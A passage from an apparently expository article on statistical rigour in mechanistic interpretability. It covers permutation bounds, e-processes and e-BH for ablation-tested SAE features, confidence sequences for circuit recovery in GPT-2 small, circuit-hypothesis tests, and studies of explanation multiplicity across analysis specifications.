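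A researcher who only wants to claim that features are associated with the labels can shuffle the labels instead of modelling the features. In a method that Hemerik describes, the researcher fixes a cutoff in advance and counts the features that pass it, first with the real labels and then with many random shuffles. If 200 features pass with the real labels, and no more than 30 pass in 95% of the shuffles, then with 95% confidence at most 30 of the 200 are null. Shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between features, so the bound accounts for the long lists of false positives that correlated features sometimes produce. *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (2018) develops bounds of this kind that hold for many lists at once. But the method tests the marginal null. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection to every feature, so it cannot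 show whether one feature adds information beyond the others.

The meaning of a limit on the false proportion also depends on the choice of null hypothesis. At any confidence level, the limit for Enkhbayar's list concerns the prediction of human sentiment labels, not the model's output.

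## Tests by intervention and claims about circuits

To test a claim about a model's output, a researcher can intervene on components instead of only recording their activations. An ablation experiment tests the right null hypothesis for such a claim, but it can still produce false findings. A network normally gives the same output each time it processes the same prompt, so the effect of an ablation on one prompt can be measured exactly. The published claim, however, is usually about the average effect over a population of prompts, and the experiment covers only a sample of them. A component with no average effect will seem to help in some samples and hurt in others.

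Testing many components by intervention produces false findings, as multiple testing usually does. Enkhbayar likewise writes that interventions provide evidence of a feature's importance but do not solve the multiple testing problem.

Interventions have the practical advantage that the researcher can usually generate more prompts until the evidence is clear. With ordinary p-values, stopping this way increases false positives. Someone who tests a null component at five evenly spaced points during an experiment, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 5%, will report it about 14% of the time. E-processes let the researcher stop at any time without this increase.

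### Bets on paired ablations

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, define an e-process as a running measure of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever the researcher stops. The version below adapts a betting method that Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies to interpretability experiments. For a single feature, it works as follows:

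1. Choose a score for the behaviour. In indirect object identification, this can be the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.
2. Draw a prompt and run the model on it twice, once normally and once with the feature ablated. Subtract the second score from the first, and limit and rescale the difference so that it lies between −1 and 1. Call the result D. The null hypothesis is that D averages zero or less, meaning that ablation does not lower the score on average.
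3. Before seeing D, choose a stake λ between 0 and 0.5. The stake may depend on the results from earlier prompts.
4. Multiply the capital, which starts at 1, by 1 + λD.
5. Draw another prompt and repeat, or stop. The capital at that point is the e-value.

The table shows five invented results with a constant stake of 0.5.

| Prompt | D | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
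| 2 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.80 |

If the null hypothesis is true, the multiplier averages at most 1 for any stake, so the capital does not grow on average. The researcher uses only past results to decide when to stop, and no such rule can make a fair or losing game profitable on average, so the expected capital at the stopping point is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the capital of a null feature has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20, so the researcher can check it after every prompt.

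Using the same prompt for both runs removes much of the noise, because some prompts are harder than others with or without the feature. If D were always 0.3, a stake of 0.5 would multiply the capital by 1.15 with each prompt and bring it past 20 after 22 prompts. The guarantee requires independent prompts from the population the claim is about, excluding any that the researcher used to choose the candidate features.

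### Six features in GPT-2 small

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, which Rudransh Khera presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, applies this approach to SAE features. Khera builds an e-process for each candidate from paired ablations, then selects features with the e-BH procedure. Results for features that share prompts will often be dependent, which e-BH allows.

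This is how the study selected the six features in GPT-2 small mentioned earlier, from 89 candidates at a 5% target. For a list of six, e-BH requires each feature to have an e-value of at least

89 / (0.05 × 6) ≈ 297.

In the example where D is always 0.3, that would take 41 prompts instead of 22. Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but an interpretation is not itself evidence that the model depends on the feature.

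Gaussian knockoffs found none on the same data, but this does not establish that ablation is more sensitive. If the knockoff analysis used the knockoff+ rule at the same 5% target, it could not have returned a list of six, because that is below the rule's minimum length. The two methods also test different null hypotheses.

Khera also ran the procedure on a synthetic task with known null features. The FDP was 0.000 in all ten runs, again with a 5% target. Ten runs show little about rare failures, since a procedure that made false discoveries in a quarter of its runs would still make none in ten runs about 6% of the time. The result agrees with the theory, which predicts an average FDP of at most 5%.

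E-BH controls only that average. Lin and colleagues define false discovery control at any stopping time as a limit on the *expected* FDP when the researcher stops, so the FDP of Khera's six features could be above 5%. Even one false discovery among the six would make it about 17%.

A stronger guarantee would require only about 30% more prompts here. If the researcher reported only features whose capital reached 89/0.05, or 1,780, the probability of even one false discovery would be at most 5%. With D always 0.3, this would take 54 prompts, compared with 41 for a list of six under e-BH. Weaker effects would require more prompts under both rules, but the ratio would stay about the same. Researchers who can easily generate prompts have little reason to settle for a guarantee about the average when they have only 89 candidates.

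Testing a dictionary with thousands of features is harder because each ablation requires another run of the model. Lin and colleagues propose concentrating the runs on candidates that e-BH has not yet selected, especially those whose evidence is growing quickly. Their procedure keeps its guarantee at any stopping time and never removes a feature it has selected. They tested it on joke ratings and watermarked text, so its performance on ablations is unknown.

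Even a list with no false discoveries would support only claims about ablation. Guo and colleagues cite Khera's study as an example of validation by ablation alone, which does not measure the effects of other interventions such as steering.

### Confidence in one effect

Asiaee uses bets of the same kind to estimate the size of an effect. The researcher first specifies a population of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The method then gives a certified range for the average score.

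One such score measures how well a set of attention heads restores a behaviour. The researcher takes a clean prompt and a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the right answer. The model then processes the corrupted prompt, but with the activations of the chosen heads copied from its run on the clean prompt. The recovery is

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

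limited to values between 0 and 1. A recovery of 1 means that these heads were enough to restore the original behaviour.

Asiaee reports the average recovery with a confidence sequence, an interval that the researcher updates after every test. With 95% confidence, *all* of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop testing once the interval is narrow enough. The researcher calculates the interval by placing a separate bet against every possible value of the average and keeping the values whose bets have not yet reached 20 times their starting capital.

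These intervals can be much narrower than those from a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives intervals whose width depends only on the number of tests. After 2,000 tests on GPT-2 small, the margin of error was about 0.5 percentage points with betting and 7 points with the simpler method. The table shows how many tests the betting method needed for circuits of different sizes on indirect object identification.

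| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests to certify at least 90% | Tests to certify at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

Three heads alone recovered almost as much as all 13, so a certified recovery of 95% for the 13 does not show that each head contributes. The other ten may still matter, because the three heads pass the right name on to the output, and their activations from the clean run may already reflect work by earlier heads.

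The certificate also depends on the interventions the researcher chose. In a separate experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped the activations of randomly chosen units between images in both networks. The two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time, and a paper could report either figure as the smaller network's fidelity.

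Each guarantee covers one average that the researcher specified in advance. It does not limit the share of false findings in a list of components. Suppose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have an effect above some threshold, and a researcher reports every head whose 95% interval lies above it. If all ten pass, up to about seven of the other 134 could also pass on average, which would make about 40% of the list false.

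Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction for the 144 intervals, which would keep the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. For future work, Asiaee proposes replacing this correction with FDR control based on e-values. FDR control would detect more components, but it would again bound only the average FDP.

### A circuit as one claim or many

Whether a circuit has an FDP depends on how the researcher states the claim. "This subgraph reproduces the model's behaviour" is a single hypothesis, so there is no proportion to calculate. "Each of these edges is necessary for the behaviour" is a list of hypotheses, and its FDP is the share of unnecessary edges. The first claim can be true even when most of the edges are unnecessary, because a working circuit may still work after someone adds a hundred useless edges.

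Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested claims of both kinds on six known circuits. Two were synthetic circuits, built into small transformers by design. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained models. Besides indirect object identification, their tasks were continuing repeated text (induction), completing a span of years with a later year (greater-than), and predicting the next variable name in a description of computer code (docstring). Shi and colleagues proposed three strict tests:

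- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the network should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges.

Unlike the first two tests, which treat the circuit as a whole, the third examines each edge. To see how much removing an unnecessary edge typically changes the circuit's score, the researchers repeatedly added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change. They did this 10,000 times for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for each of the others. They then classed an original edge as unnecessary if they could reject the hypothesis that removing it changed the score more than at least 90% of these random removals did. They used a Bonferroni correction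 for the number of edges.

In this test, the null hypothesis is that the edge matters, the reverse of the null hypotheses in the rest of the field. The correction therefore limits the risk of wrongly calling a necessary edge unnecessary, but not the number of unnecessary edges left in a circuit that passes. An edge may pass because it is necessary or because the evidence against it was too weak.

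The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model. If the greater-than circuit is read as a list of necessary edges, its FDP would therefore be roughly 50%.

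These circuits were still much better than chance. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than matched the model's behaviour more closely than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model. This supports the claim about each circuit as a whole, even though many of its edges are unnecessary.

Méloux and colleagues later described these tests as the closest existing version of the comparisons with random networks that they recommend. But they also cite studies in which causal methods produced explanations even for random networks. Correcting for the number of edges does not address this problem, because the correction takes the method of finding and testing the circuit as given.

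### One task and thousands of defensible analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the choice of method matters. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model would submit compatible explanations. The test case was again indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

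Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score edges, what to replace an ablated activation with, how to measure performance, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring methods failed to run, leaving 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for choosing circuit size. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves.

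In 73.2% of pairs, the two specifications led to different statements. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to a large set of components mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a small set mainly in late layers. In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of the edges that appeared in either.

Differences in circuit size explain much of the disagreement about the statements. Among pairs of discovered circuits with the same number of edges, 27.5% led to different statements, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the model, but they were more consistent than random circuits only up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits gave more consistent statements, because a random selection that large includes edges connected to nearly every component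 and almost always leads to the same description.

The 73.2% figure applies to this set of specifications, and Mahale studied only one model and one task. The design gave each of the four performance measures an equal share of the specifications, but about 52% of the specifications that produced a circuit used the same measure. That imbalance alone does not explain the disagreement, since 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when both used the same measure.

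### Different edges, similar computation

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and has to predict "D". They built versions of the task from rarer and more common words and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. For all of them, they used the same discovery algorithm, which removes edges that have little effect on the output.

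The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but this does not establish that the model processes the two kinds of word differently. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of word also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most word groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with words of similar frequency gave different circuits that performed the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent subgraphs.

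To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests correctly found that the circuits differed in function. In the main experiment, the tests could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

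Whether a circuit appears to work also depends on which connections the researcher keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, rather than only the selected edges. If such a study reports a list of edges, it has not tested that list. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

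If all the circuits in Mahale's study were equivalent in this way, the disagreement between them would be less serious. Mahale checked this by comparing which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but their accuracies would produce nearly that much agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

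This is good evidence that the circuits behave differently, but weaker evidence that the model has several mechanisms for the task. The smallest circuits in Mahale's study had an accuracy of about 51%. If a correct answer means preferring the right name of the two, that is barely better than chance, and two sets of random answers would also have a kappa near zero. Mahale found circuits using methods that score each edge separately, mostly from gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested one such method at the same circuit sizes as their main algorithm. In the larger models, it recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while the main algorithm recovered 79–99%. Some of the disagreement between Mahale's circuits may therefore come from circuits that do not perform the task well.

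The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and varied the words, while Mahale varied the method. Circuits from one good method may be interchangeable even if circuits from different methods are not.

### Error rates and the choice of specification

An FDR or a 95% limit describes what would happen if the researcher repeated the *same* analysis on new data. In Mahale's study, the random seed determined which prompts the analysis used, so changing only the seed amounts to such a repetition. Pairs of specifications with the same seed disagreed 73.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as pairs chosen at random. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore remained when the prompts were the same, and an error rate for a single specification does not cover it.

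Changing the specification of an intervention can change the null hypothesis. An edge may have no effect when the researcher replaces its activation with zero, but a large effect when the researcher replaces it with an activation from another prompt. Two analysts could both use valid error control and report entirely different edges, each list with an FDP of 0%, because they tested different claims. Disagreement between their lists does not prove that either contains false discoveries.

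Choosing a specification after seeing the results is a separate problem because it can invalidate the error rate. Suppose every component is null and each analysis has an FDR of 10%, and therefore a 10% chance of reporting anything. An analyst who tries 20 independent specifications has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one finding, and every finding will be false. Specifications that share data are not independent, so the true probability would usually be lower, but it could still be well above 10%.

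A researcher who fixes several specifications in advance can use e-values to cover them all at once. Suppose an edge has a valid e-value under each of ten specifications. The smallest of the ten is a valid e-value for the hypothesis that the edge is null under at least one specification, because it cannot exceed the e-value from a specification where the edge is null. Applying e-BH to these smallest values controls the FDR for the claim that each reported edge is relevant under all ten specifications. Mahale's circuits shared so few edges that the resulting list might be very short or empty.

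Mahale proposes a different check, in which the analyst declares all the defensible specifications and reports what share of them lead to the most common statement. The most lenient version requires 80%, and indirect object identification reached 41.1%. This share measures agreement rather than error, so if most of the specifications had the same flaw, they could agree on a false statement. Mahale calculates no p-values across specifications because they are selected deliberately rather than sampled at random.
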